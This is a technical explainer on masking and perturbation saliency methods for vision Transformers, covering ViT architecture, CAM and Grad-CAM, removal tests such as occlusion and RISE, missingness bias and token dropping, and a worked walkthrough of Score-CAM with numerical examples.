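# Masking and perturbation explanations for vision Transformers: Score-CAM, ViT-CX and AtMan

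## How vision Transformers classify images and how removal tests explain them

A vision Transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and repeatedly mixing information between them. It gives the image a score for every class on its list, such as "goldfish" or "tiger cat", but does not show which part of the image produced the score. A saliency map is a heatmap that tries to show this by giving each pixel or square a number for its importance to an output. Such maps can help explain mistakes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used one to investigate why a standard classifier had found a cow in a photograph of sheep, and their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

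One way to get these numbers is to remove part of what the model processes, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. These methods differ mostly in what they remove. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) and *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) hide parts of the image, chosen using patterns from inside the network. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) leaves the image as it is and weakens the influence of one piece of it inside the model. The effect of each intervention depends on how the model gets from pixels to a class.

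### From pixels to a class score

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision Transformer, or ViT, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They fed pieces of images to an architecture designed for text, changing it as little as possible. Their base model, ViT-B/16, has 86 million parameters and can classify, for example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

The model cuts the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. That makes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A learned matrix converts these numbers into a vector, the patch embedding, which in this model also happens to have 768 entries. (The larger ViT-L/16 turns the same 768 numbers into 1,024.)

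A patch embedding doesn't record where the patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position embedding, a different one for each place in the grid. In a test with five labelled images per class on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, position embeddings raised ViT-B/16's score only from 61.4% to 64.2%.

The vectors that the Transformer processes are called tokens. There are 196 tokens for the image patches, plus a class token that doesn't represent any patch. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and after the Transformer has processed it, the classifier uses it to make the prediction. The full sequence therefore has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

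This sequence passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, followed by a small two-layer network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. In the attention step, learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value vector. ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel "heads", so each vector has 768 / 12 = 64 entries. To update a token, a head takes the dot product of its query with every token's key and divides each product by √64 = 8, which gives one attention logit per pair. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output for the token is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights.

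Suppose there were only three tokens, with attention logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Deleting the token with logit 2 changes the remaining weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so removing one token raises the weights of all the others.

The layer joins the outputs of the 12 heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the vector that the token already had. This addition is a residual connection, and the MLP has one too. With z for the tokens entering a layer:

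z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(norm(z′)) + z′

where "norm" rescales each token's vector. A token at the seventh layer is thus its starting embedding plus everything the layers have added since.

After the last layer, the model normalises the class token, and a linear classifier turns its 768 numbers into 1,000 logits, one per class. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and a class's probability can fall while its logit stays the same if another class's logit rises. Not every ViT has a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried classifying the average of the patch tokens, which worked about as well once they changed the learning rate.

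Each patch token keeps its place in the grid through every layer, which makes it easy to draw a heatmap. Laying out the 196 values of any one of the 768 coordinates on the 14 by 14 grid gives a small picture called a feature map. But attention mixes information between tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image already in the lowest layers, and that most heads attend widely in the second half of the network. By then, the token for the top left corner may hold a good deal of information about the bottom right. A map that reads importance off the grid assumes that this mixing is limited.

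### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Feature maps became a tool of explanation before ViTs existed, in convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image and record each filter's response at every position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that sum each final feature map over all positions and then apply one linear layer. For a given class, that layer has a weight wₖ for each feature map fₖ. The class activation map (CAM) applies the same weights before the summing:

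M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Suppose a network has an "ear" map and a "grass" map on a 2 by 2 grid. The ear map is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The grass map is 0 at the top left and 1, 1 and 2 in the other cells. If the class "dog" has weight 2 for ears and −1 for grass, the activation map is 8 at the top left and −1, −1 and −2 elsewhere. These values add up to 4, which is also the logit the network calculates, 2 × 4 − 1 × 4. Leaving aside any constant bias, the map divides the logit exactly among the positions.

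This works only if nothing but pooling and one linear layer stands between the feature maps and the classes. To get weights for other networks, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned to gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ,ⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the logit of the class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at one grid position, and Z is the number of positions. The weight measures how much the logit would rise, on average over positions, for a tiny increase in the feature map. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero to keep only evidence for the class. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, its weights equal theirs up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

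The choice of layer matters on a ViT. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a comparison of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) drop the class token and arrange the patch tokens as a grid. They use the normalised tokens that enter the last layer's attention, where the patches can still affect the class token through their keys and values. The last layer's output would not work because the classifier uses only the class token from it, so the final patch tokens have no effect on the logit and their gradients are all zero.

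Some researchers wanted weights that did not come from gradients. Wang and colleagues give saturation as one reason. A sigmoid unit with input 8 outputs 0.9997, but its slope is only about 0.0003, so the gradient makes the input look irrelevant. Yet if removing an object lowered that input from 8 to −2, the output would drop to 0.12. Gradients in deep networks can also be noisy, which makes the resulting heatmaps speckled.

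The Score-CAM paper also describes a problem with gradient-based weights that it calls "false confidence". It takes three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, keeps only the part of the image that each one highlights, and measures the class score. The map with the largest weight, which covers a head, raises the score least. This is only one example, but it does show that the gradient is a poor substitute for the masking experiment. The gradient is the slope of the class score at the complete image, while the masking experiment measures the effect of a region when the rest of the image is removed. Readers usually take a bright region on a heatmap to mean something closer to the masking result.

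Deiseroth and colleagues object to the backward pass because of the memory it uses. The computer has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, which they say takes almost twice the GPU memory. An operator who wants explanations on demand often has to leave half the memory idle the rest of the time. They are concerned with large generative models that take text and images together, and the argument is much weaker for a classifier the size of ViT-B/16.

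### The removal recipe

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. These methods create altered versions of the input or of the model's internal state, run the model on each to get a class score, and combine the scores into one number per pixel or patch.

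When the alteration is a mask, the combining step has a simple standard form. A mask Mᵢ is an array the size of the image with values from 0 to 1 that say how much of each pixel to keep. Write X ⊙ Mᵢ for the image X with each pixel multiplied by its mask value, and f for the class score. The saliency of pixel x is then

S(x) = Σᵢ f(X ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(x)

Xie and colleagues compare each mask to a team of pixels. The model scores each team, and a pixel's total is the sum of the scores of the teams it belongs to. For display, one rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

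Occlusion is the oldest and simplest removal test. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". This is a leave-out test, which removes one region and measures how far the class score falls. A keep-only test shows the model one region alone. Each occlusion mask is 0 inside the square and 1 outside, and a pixel's total is the sum of the scores from the masked images in which it is visible. Suppose four squares tile an image, and the score is 0.2 when the square over the face is hidden and 0.9 when any other is. A pixel in the face is visible in the three images that scored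 0.9, so its total is 2.7. Any other pixel gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. Rescaling these totals to run from 0 to 1 gives the face a value of 1 and everything else 0.

Multiplying the pixels by zero turns the square black, whereas Zeiler and Fergus used grey. The replacement content is called the baseline, and it can change the result.

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many randomly chosen places at once. To make a mask, it fills a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, chosen at random with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset. The coarse grid avoids two problems with masking single pixels. Switching them on and off can change a network's output for reasons that have little to do with the image's content, and there would be 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, compared with 2 to the power of 49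 for the small grid. RISE then applies the formula for S(x) and divides by the number of masks and by the average mask value to estimate the expected class score given that pixel x is visible.

Suppose an image has two regions, and the score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only region A, 0.1 with only region B, and 0 with neither. This expectation is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 for region A and (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 for region B. Region B gets 0.5 even though adding it raises the score by only 0.1 whether or not A is visible, because A is also visible half the time that B is. The difference between two regions' values on such a map is therefore more informative than either value alone.

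Neither method uses the model's internals, so both work on a ViT without changes, which is how Nishankar and colleagues ran them. Both are slow because every masked image needs a full forward pass. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one convolutional network and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy. For comparison, they chose an occlusion square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, which needs 21 × 21 = 441 passes if the square stays inside the image.

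### Three ways to score a saliency map

Different methods produce different maps for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to compare them. They mostly want to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that involve no human judgement of where the evidence ought to be. They point out that a model may well use the road to recognise a car, and comparing the map with a box drawn round the car would then penalise a correct map.

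Their deletion test removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, by setting them to a constant value. It measures the class probability after each step and plots it against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve (AUC), and lower is better, since removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. Suppose the probability is 0.9 at the start and 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 after each successive quarter of the pixels is removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.24. A map that ranked the pixels badly might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, with an area of about 0.56.

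The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again with the most salient first. Unlike in the deletion test, a larger area under the curve is better. Class probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for example, give an area of 0.70. With the convolutional network ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE averaged 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM averaged 0.123 and 0.677.

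The pointing game, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, uses human annotation. It takes the highest point of the map for a class and counts a hit if that point lies on an annotated object of the class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of hits within each class, averaged over the classes. With 8 hits in 10 images of dogs and 3 in 5 images of cats, the score is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%. Pooling all 15 images would give 73%. Zhang and colleagues widened every annotated region by 15 pixels, to be fair to methods with very coarse maps. They also reported the accuracy of always pointing at the centre of the image, which was 69.5% on the photographs of PASCAL VOC07 and 27.7% on the more crowded scenes of COCO.

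## Choosing what counts as removing part of an image

Anyone who runs a removal test has to decide how much of the image to hide at a time and what to replace it with. Either decision can change the saliency map, even if the model and image stay the same.

### Keep-only and leave-out tests

Suppose an image has just two patches, A and B, each showing a dog's face. The model gives "dog" a score of 1 if it finds a face in either patch and 0 otherwise. In a keep-only test, each patch scores 1 on its own. In a leave-out test, removing either patch doesn't change the model's score because the other still shows a face. Both patches therefore get 0 and the leave-out map is blank, even though the model uses only these two patches.

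Now suppose a model gives "bicycle" a score of 1 only if it finds a wheel in both patch A and patch B, and 0 otherwise. The keep-only test gives both patches 0, because either wheel alone scores 0. The leave-out test gives both patches 1, because removing either wheel lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Covert writes the two tests as differences. If u(S) is the class score when the model receives only the patches in the set S, and D is the set of all patches, then

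keep-only score of patch i = u({i}) − u({ })

leave-out score of patch i = u(D) − u(D without i)

The term u({ }) is the score of an image with everything hidden. It need not be zero, since the model still assigns a probability to every class when the picture is completely black.

A keep-only test shows whether a region is enough for the prediction, while a leave-out test shows whether the region is necessary when everything else is in view. For example, keeping only a dog's ears tests whether a model can recognise the dog by them, and leaving out a hospital's stamp on an X-ray tests whether the stamp affects the diagnosis.

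Most photographs contain several regions with nearly the same evidence, such as many patches of the same fur. Covert warns that leave-out scores can be close to zero for every region in such a group, even if the group as a whole matters a lot. Hiding a larger region helps, as long as it covers the whole group.

The Shapley value is a more thorough alternative. It adds a patch to every possible set of other patches and takes a weighted average of the changes in score. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) applied it to ViTs in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. For the dog model, adding A to an empty image raises the score by 1, and adding it when B is already present raises the score by 0, so A gets 0.5. For the bicycle model the two changes are 0 and 1, and A again gets 0.5. The map is not blank in either example, but it doesn't distinguish the two models, whereas the pair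 of simple tests does. Shapley values also take much more computation. A leave-out map of 196 patches takes 197 forward passes, while Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, needs more than 100,000 to converge on a ViT.

A badly chosen replacement can distort the results far more when a test keeps only one patch of 196 than when it removes only one, because the replacement covers 99.5% of the image instead of about 0.5%.

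### What to put in the gap

In principle, one could fill the gap with everything that could plausibly be there given the rest of the picture, run the model on each version and average the scores, giving more weight to more likely contents. Covert proves that this is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the distribution of real images. But it may not be what the user wants. If a dog's body is visible, nearly every plausible filling for the place of its head is a dog's head, so the average score hardly falls. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for photographs, so researchers use baselines that need less computation, each of which assumes something about how the model responds.

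Black is the most common choice, but a network trained on photographs can treat black as evidence rather than the absence of it, because it has learned from pictures of black cats, tyres and night skies. A black square also adds four sharp edges to the picture.

Replacing hidden pixels with the dataset's mean colour can give a different result from the ideal average, even though the mean seems more neutral. Covert points out that the two results match if pixels are independent and the model is linear, but neither condition holds for an image classifier. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 for both values but 0 for the grey in between. Averaging the outputs gives 1, while using the average pixel gives 0.

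Black and the mean colour are easy to confuse in code because both can be represented by zero. Software normally prepares an image for the network by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. The usual ImageNet values for red are 0.485 and 0.229, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a black pixel becomes −2.12 and a pixel of mean brightness becomes 0. Multiplying by a mask before this step makes the removed region black, while multiplying after it makes the region the mean colour. Two programs can therefore both implement X ⊙ M and produce different maps. In a ViT, the embedding of a patch of normalised zeros contains only a learned constant and the position embedding, but the patch is still a token that other tokens can attend to.

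Blurring avoids flat colours and hard edges, but it leaves some of the evidence in the image. Covert gives mountains as an example of objects too large for a blur to remove. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed. A small drop in score after blurring might mean that the region is unimportant, or just that the model can still recognise it.

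Replacing a region with random noise destroys its content completely. This method relies on the assumption that the noise itself doesn't affect the model's output. The result also depends on the particular noise, so one should average over several draws. A generative model can instead fill the region with realistic new content. With a good generator, this comes closest to the ideal average, although a single filled-in version is only one of the samples to be averaged.

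ViTs also allow token dropping, which deletes a patch's token from the sequence. This assumes that the model works normally on an incomplete sequence, although ordinary classifiers are trained only on complete ones.

### The experiments that established missingness bias

Missingness bias is error caused by the model reacting to the replacement content or the mask's pattern. Jain and colleagues measured it by comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a small vision Transformer with 22 million. They took 10,000 ImageNet validation images and removed more and more 16-by-16-pixel patches, painting them black for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S. They removed the patches in random order, most salient first or least salient first, using the same saliency ranking for both models.

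One example is a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. "Crossword puzzle" plausibly describes the grid of scattered black squares, but not the visible parts of the worm. ViT-S still classified the image as a flatworm in most cases, and once as a sea slug.

To see whether this happened in general, Jain and colleagues counted how often each model predicted each class. ImageNet's validation images are spread evenly over the classes, so an accurate model should predict all of them about equally often. They measured how even the predictions were using entropy, which is about 10 bits if 1,000 classes are predicted equally often, and about 6 bits if half of all predictions are "maze" and the rest are spread evenly. As the researchers blacked out more patches, ResNet-50's entropy fell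 steeply, and its predictions became concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed close to uniform.

A model may reasonably change its prediction when important patches are removed, but ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. ViT-S, by contrast, kept most of its predictions after losing large parts of the image.

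The researchers also checked whether the new predictions were still relevant to the image. They measured how closely each new class was related to the original one using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were largely irrelevant to the input. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the original.

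One possible remedy is to train the model on images with missing patches. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S behaved about the same as before. They concluded that a ViT with dropped tokens doesn't need retraining. That would help, because a map made with a retrained network explains the new network, which may use the image differently from the original.

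They then tested how missingness bias affects saliency maps from the explanation method LIME. LIME randomly switches regions of the image on and off, here 1,000 times per image, and fits a linear model that predicts the class's logit based on which regions are on. Each region's weight in this model is its importance.

The colour of a neutral baseline would not affect the map. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight baseline colours, setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1, and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of regions that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of 20 regions with 10 in common have a similarity of 10 / 30 = 0.33. For ResNet-50, maps of the same prediction were barely more similar than random maps. For ViT-S, the similarity was always 1 because dropping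 tokens involves no colour. Dropping tokens therefore avoids an arbitrary choice of colour, but the perfect similarity does not show that the maps are correct.

A top-k ablation test gives better evidence. It removes the k regions that a map ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. For each network, the researchers tried four maps: its own LIME map, one from a copy of the network trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so blacking out random patches had as much effect as blacking out the patches ranked most important. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed predictions fastest, followed by the map from its copy, while the ResNet-50 map and the random map had little effect. After the retraining with missing patches, the maps for ResNet-50 also differed in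 how fast they changed its predictions.

In the ViT-S experiment, both LIME and the test dropped tokens. The result therefore shows that the map predicts the effect of dropping tokens, but not that it would predict the effect of a real change to the scene, such as the dog's owner stepping out of the photograph.

Jain and colleagues found the same difference between the networks with three other kinds of convolutional network. They also found it when they filled the removed regions with a mean colour, a random colour or random noise, and when the regions were irregular instead of square. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it. When the team removed people from 21,634 photographs, the list of other objects that the models reported changed less for the ViT.

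### Painting over pixels on a vision Transformer

The main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. Score-CAM and ViT-CX change pixels, so anyone applying them to a ViT needs to know how it reacts to altered pixels. Jain and colleagues tested this in an appendix by blacking out pixels for ViT-S. The bias was much smaller than in ResNet-50 on all three measures (entropy, changed predictions and WordNet similarity), but larger than when they dropped the tokens. A good part of the advantage therefore comes from the architecture, and dropping tokens adds to it.

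Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues had already found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) that ViTs cope well with hidden patches. Despite its name, their PatchDrop procedure sets pixels to zero and leaves every token in the sequence. With a random half of the patches black, ResNet50 classified 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of almost the same size, classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly with nine tenths of the image black.

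They attribute this robustness to attention adapting to the image. When they averaged attention over the validation set, the early layers attended to all areas, and the later ones concentrated on the patches still visible. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, including to the black squares and their edges. The robustness also seems to carry over to larger systems. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that models combining a language model with a vision Transformer perform relatively well on images with blacked-out patches.

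These results mostly measure accuracy, but a saliency map depends on differences between class scores, which can shift a good deal before the predicted class changes. Naseer and colleagues also compared the final class token of each blacked-out image with that of the original. For DeiT-B, the correlation was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches hidden, 0.77 with half and 0.56 with three quarters. For ResNet50's final features, it was 0.32, 0.13 and 0.07. The ViT's representation is far more stable, but it still changes, and these correlations don't show how much of the change comes from lost information and how much from the black pixels themselves.

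Robustness is also a problem for leave-out tests. If a model can recognise most images from half of their patches, removing one patch will usually make little difference, as with the two dog faces.

### How token dropping works

To drop patches, Jain and colleagues convert all 196 patches to tokens and add the position embeddings. They then delete the dropped patches' tokens and pass the rest through the layers with the class token. Each remaining token keeps its original position embedding, so a patch from the bottom right corner is still encoded as being there even if every patch above it is gone.

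A plain ViT accepts the shorter sequence without any change to its weights, because its layers don't depend on the number of tokens. Dropping tokens is also faster than painting over them, because each head computes fewer attention logits. Removing half of the patches leaves 99 of the original 197 tokens and reduces the logits per head from 38,809 to 9,801.

Covert and colleagues used attention masking, which has the same effect. It keeps all the tokens but changes the attention logits that lead to hidden ones to a large negative number, in every layer. The softmax turns these logits into weights of practically zero, so the visible tokens receive nothing from the hidden ones. (AtMan also intervenes on attention logits, but it can weaken a token's influence without cutting it off.)

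Masking a token before the softmax has a different effect from masking it afterward. In the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, masking the first before the softmax is equivalent to deleting it, and the other two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other two at their original 0.24 and 0.09. These add up to only 0.33, so the head's output is much weaker than what the next layer normally receives.

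Masking before the softmax avoids this but increases the weights of the remaining tokens. Suppose the first token shows grass and the second a dog's ear. Removing the grass triples the weight of the ear, which may raise the class score for "dog". A leave-out test would then give the grass a negative score, even if the grass contained no evidence against a dog. In a real image with 197 tokens, the effect of removing one is usually much smaller, but it grows if that token receives a lot of attention or if many tokens are removed at once.

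The gap left by removed tokens can also carry information, because the remaining tokens keep their positions. Covert and colleagues saw this when they removed the patches that different saliency maps ranked highest and retrained a classifier on what was left. Their own maps did worse than several others, apparently because the new classifier could use the shape and position of the missing object. When they retrained without position embeddings, their maps caused the fastest fall in accuracy for small numbers of removed patches. An ordinary ViT has not learned to use gaps in this way, but the experiment shows that the information is available. Painted masks have the same problem, which ViT-CX illustrates with the silhouette of a goldfish.

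Dropping also works only with whole patches. If a region covers part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token, so removing a square of 16 by 16 pixels where four patches meet would drop four times its area. A token is either in the sequence or out of it, so dropping cannot reproduce the intermediate mask values, such as 0.4, that Score-CAM and ViT-CX use. One would have to round them to 0 or 1 first.

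Some vision Transformers need the complete grid of patches. *Swin Transformer* (2021) introduced a model that starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and calculates attention only within local windows. Between stages, it joins the vectors of each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring patches and passes the result through a linear layer, so a missing patch leaves a quarter of that layer's input empty. Filling the gap with zeros would mean using a baseline again. Windows that have lost different numbers of tokens are also awkward to process together. For training on partly hidden images, *Green Hierarchical Vision Transformer for Masked Image Modeling* (2022) packs the uneven windows into groups of equal size and blocks attention between tokens from different windows, which takes much more work than deleting tokens from a list.

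### When too much of the image is missing

Covert and colleagues were less optimistic than Jain and colleagues about using a ViT without retraining. They took ViT-Base classifiers for ten ImageNet classes, X-rays of bones and joints, and pet breeds, and removed random patches by masking attention before or after the softmax, setting the patches or their embeddings to zero, or replacing them with random patches from other images. Most of these methods worked well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, the predictions moved further from those for the full image as more patches were removed, including with attention masking.

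Jain and colleagues mainly looked at which class had the highest probability, while Covert and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the class probabilities and is 0 only if they are the same. If the probabilities of two classes change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40, the predicted class stays the same but the divergence is 0.33. The divergence is more relevant to saliency maps, which use the scores themselves. However, not all of it is necessarily bias, since a model should become less certain when it has less information.

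The one-quarter limit affects some tests much more than others. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop one token at a time and rely on the earlier finding that this mitigates missingness bias. Their test removes only 1 patch of 196, which is well within the limit, while tests that keep only a small region remove far more than a quarter of the image.

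To handle the removal of many patches, Covert and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each classifier. They trained the copy to match the original's prediction for the full image when given only a random subset of patches, from nearly none to nearly all. The best such copy would output the ideal prediction, which is the original's average over everything that the hidden patches might contain. After this training, attention masking and zeroed patches worked about equally well, and better than any method without fine-tuning. The choice of baseline matters much less once a network has learned to treat blank patches as unknown. The drawback is again that the map explains the copy rather than the original classifier.

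Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tried to correct the bias without changing the network. In one example, a ViT correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover only irrelevant areas. They measure missingness bias as the KL divergence between how often the model predicts each class on masked images and on clean ones. If it calls 50% of clean scans healthy and 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

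This measure can count sensible behaviour as bias, because a scan with the tumour hidden should look healthy. Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift towards "healthy" remained when they avoided hiding the central patches, where tumours are most likely, so hidden tumours are unlikely to explain the whole shift.

Their correction replaces the logit vector z of a masked image with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected logits predict the class the model gave the clean image. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. Each correction has six parameters for two classes but 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they warn of overfitting. On medical data, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or masking its attention did. It also made LIME maps for the brain scans better at identifying regions sufficient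 to preserve the model's confidence.

Sridhar and colleagues take this as a sign that missingness bias is often superficial, a distortion of the outputs that a simple formula can undo. That may be true of class frequencies, but a saliency map depends on differences between masked images. Two masks that hide the same amount get the same b, which cancels when we subtract their logits. Only W can change which of the two regions looks more important, and because it acts only on the logits, it can't restore evidence that the network lost in an earlier layer.

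## Score-CAM: weighting feature maps by the score of the masked image

Score-CAM runs one soft keep-only test for each feature map in a chosen layer. RISE makes its masks at random, but Wang and colleagues make theirs from the feature maps, because in a convolutional network each map is bright where the network has found a particular pattern, such as fur or a wheel. Score-CAM enlarges each map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask that keeps the bright places and hides the rest. The higher the class score of the masked image, the larger the feature map's weight in the final heatmap.

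### The algorithm step by step

Score-CAM takes an image X, a class, a layer and a baseline image X_b that contains no evidence for any class. Wang and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because feature extraction ends there, but any convolutional layer works.

1. Run the image through the network once and store the layer's feature maps A₁ to A_K.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image.
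3. Rescale each enlarged map to run from 0 to 1, which gives the mask Mₖ = (Aₖ − min Aₖ) / (max Aₖ − min Aₖ).
4. Multiply the image by each mask.
5. Run the network on every masked image and calculate Sₖ = f(X ⊙ Mₖ) − f(X_b), where f is the class score.
6. Turn these scores into weights with a softmax across the feature maps: αₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ).
7. Add up the feature maps with these weights, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ, and set negative totals to zero.

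The convolutional network VGG-16, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer. An explanation therefore takes 512 forward passes for the masked images, plus one to obtain the maps and one for the baseline.

For example, suppose a picture shows a dog on grass, and a layer has three feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid. The face map is 10 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The fur map is 4 at the top left, 8 at the top right and 0 in the bottom row. The grass map is 0 in the top row, 5 at the bottom left and 10 at the bottom right. After rescaling, the face mask keeps only the top left. The fur mask keeps the top left at half strength and the top right at full strength, and the grass mask keeps the bottom left at half strength and the bottom right at full strength.

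Suppose the three masked images give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.457, 0.338 and 0.205. The top left gets 0.457 × 10 + 0.338 × 4 = 5.9, the top right 2.7, the bottom left 1.0 and the bottom right 2.1. Rescaling these values for display gives 1, 0.34, 0 and 0.21.

The test used the rescaled feature maps, but the last step adds up the original ones, so the size of a map's values affects the heatmap. If the grass map had values of 50 and 100 instead of 5 and 10, its mask, score and weight would be the same. But the bottom right would get 20.5, making the grass the brightest part of the heatmap. The general removal recipe avoids this problem because it adds up the masks themselves.

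### Probabilities, logits and two softmaxes

The score of the baseline image has no effect on the softmax weights. If we write b for that score and sₖ for the score of masked image k before the subtraction, then

exp(sₖ − b) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − b) = exp(−b) exp(sₖ) / (exp(−b) Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Subtracting the same number from every score cancels out, so a program can skip this forward pass. The colour of the hidden pixels still matters because it changes the masked images. Wang and colleagues set the baseline to zero and apply the masks after normalising the image, so the hidden regions take on the dataset's mean colour.

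The subtraction does matter in their formal definition of Score-CAM, which uses Sₖ as the weight, with no softmax across feature maps. If the blank image scored 0.2, the three maps in the example would get weights of 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1, and the grass would count against the dog. With the softmax, every weight is positive, so no feature map can count against the class. The final step of setting negative totals to zero then changes nothing in a network like VGG-16 if the maps are taken after the layer's ReLU, which has already removed all negative values.

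It matters more whether f is a probability or a logit, and the paper is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues define the network's output as a probability distribution and argue in the text for "post-softmax" scores, but they call the class score a logit in a comment in their algorithm. The word "softmax" is also confusing because the method can apply one softmax across the classes to turn logits into probabilities and another across the feature maps to turn scores into weights.

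Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the softmax across feature maps can make one weight at most e (about 2.7) times as large as another. In the example, the face mask scored nine times as high as the grass mask, but its weight is only 2.2 times as large. With hundreds of maps, the weights become nearly uniform. If one of 512 masked images had a probability of 1 and all the others had 0, its map would get a weight of 0.0053 and each of the others 0.0019, so the other 511 maps would together have more than 99% of the weight.

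Logits have the opposite effect. If the three masked images gave "dog" logits of 8, 5 and 1, the weights would be 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001. The displayed value of the top right, where most of the fur is, would fall from 0.34 to 0.04. A logit that is higher by three gives a weight 20 times as large, so one or two feature maps can determine the whole heatmap.

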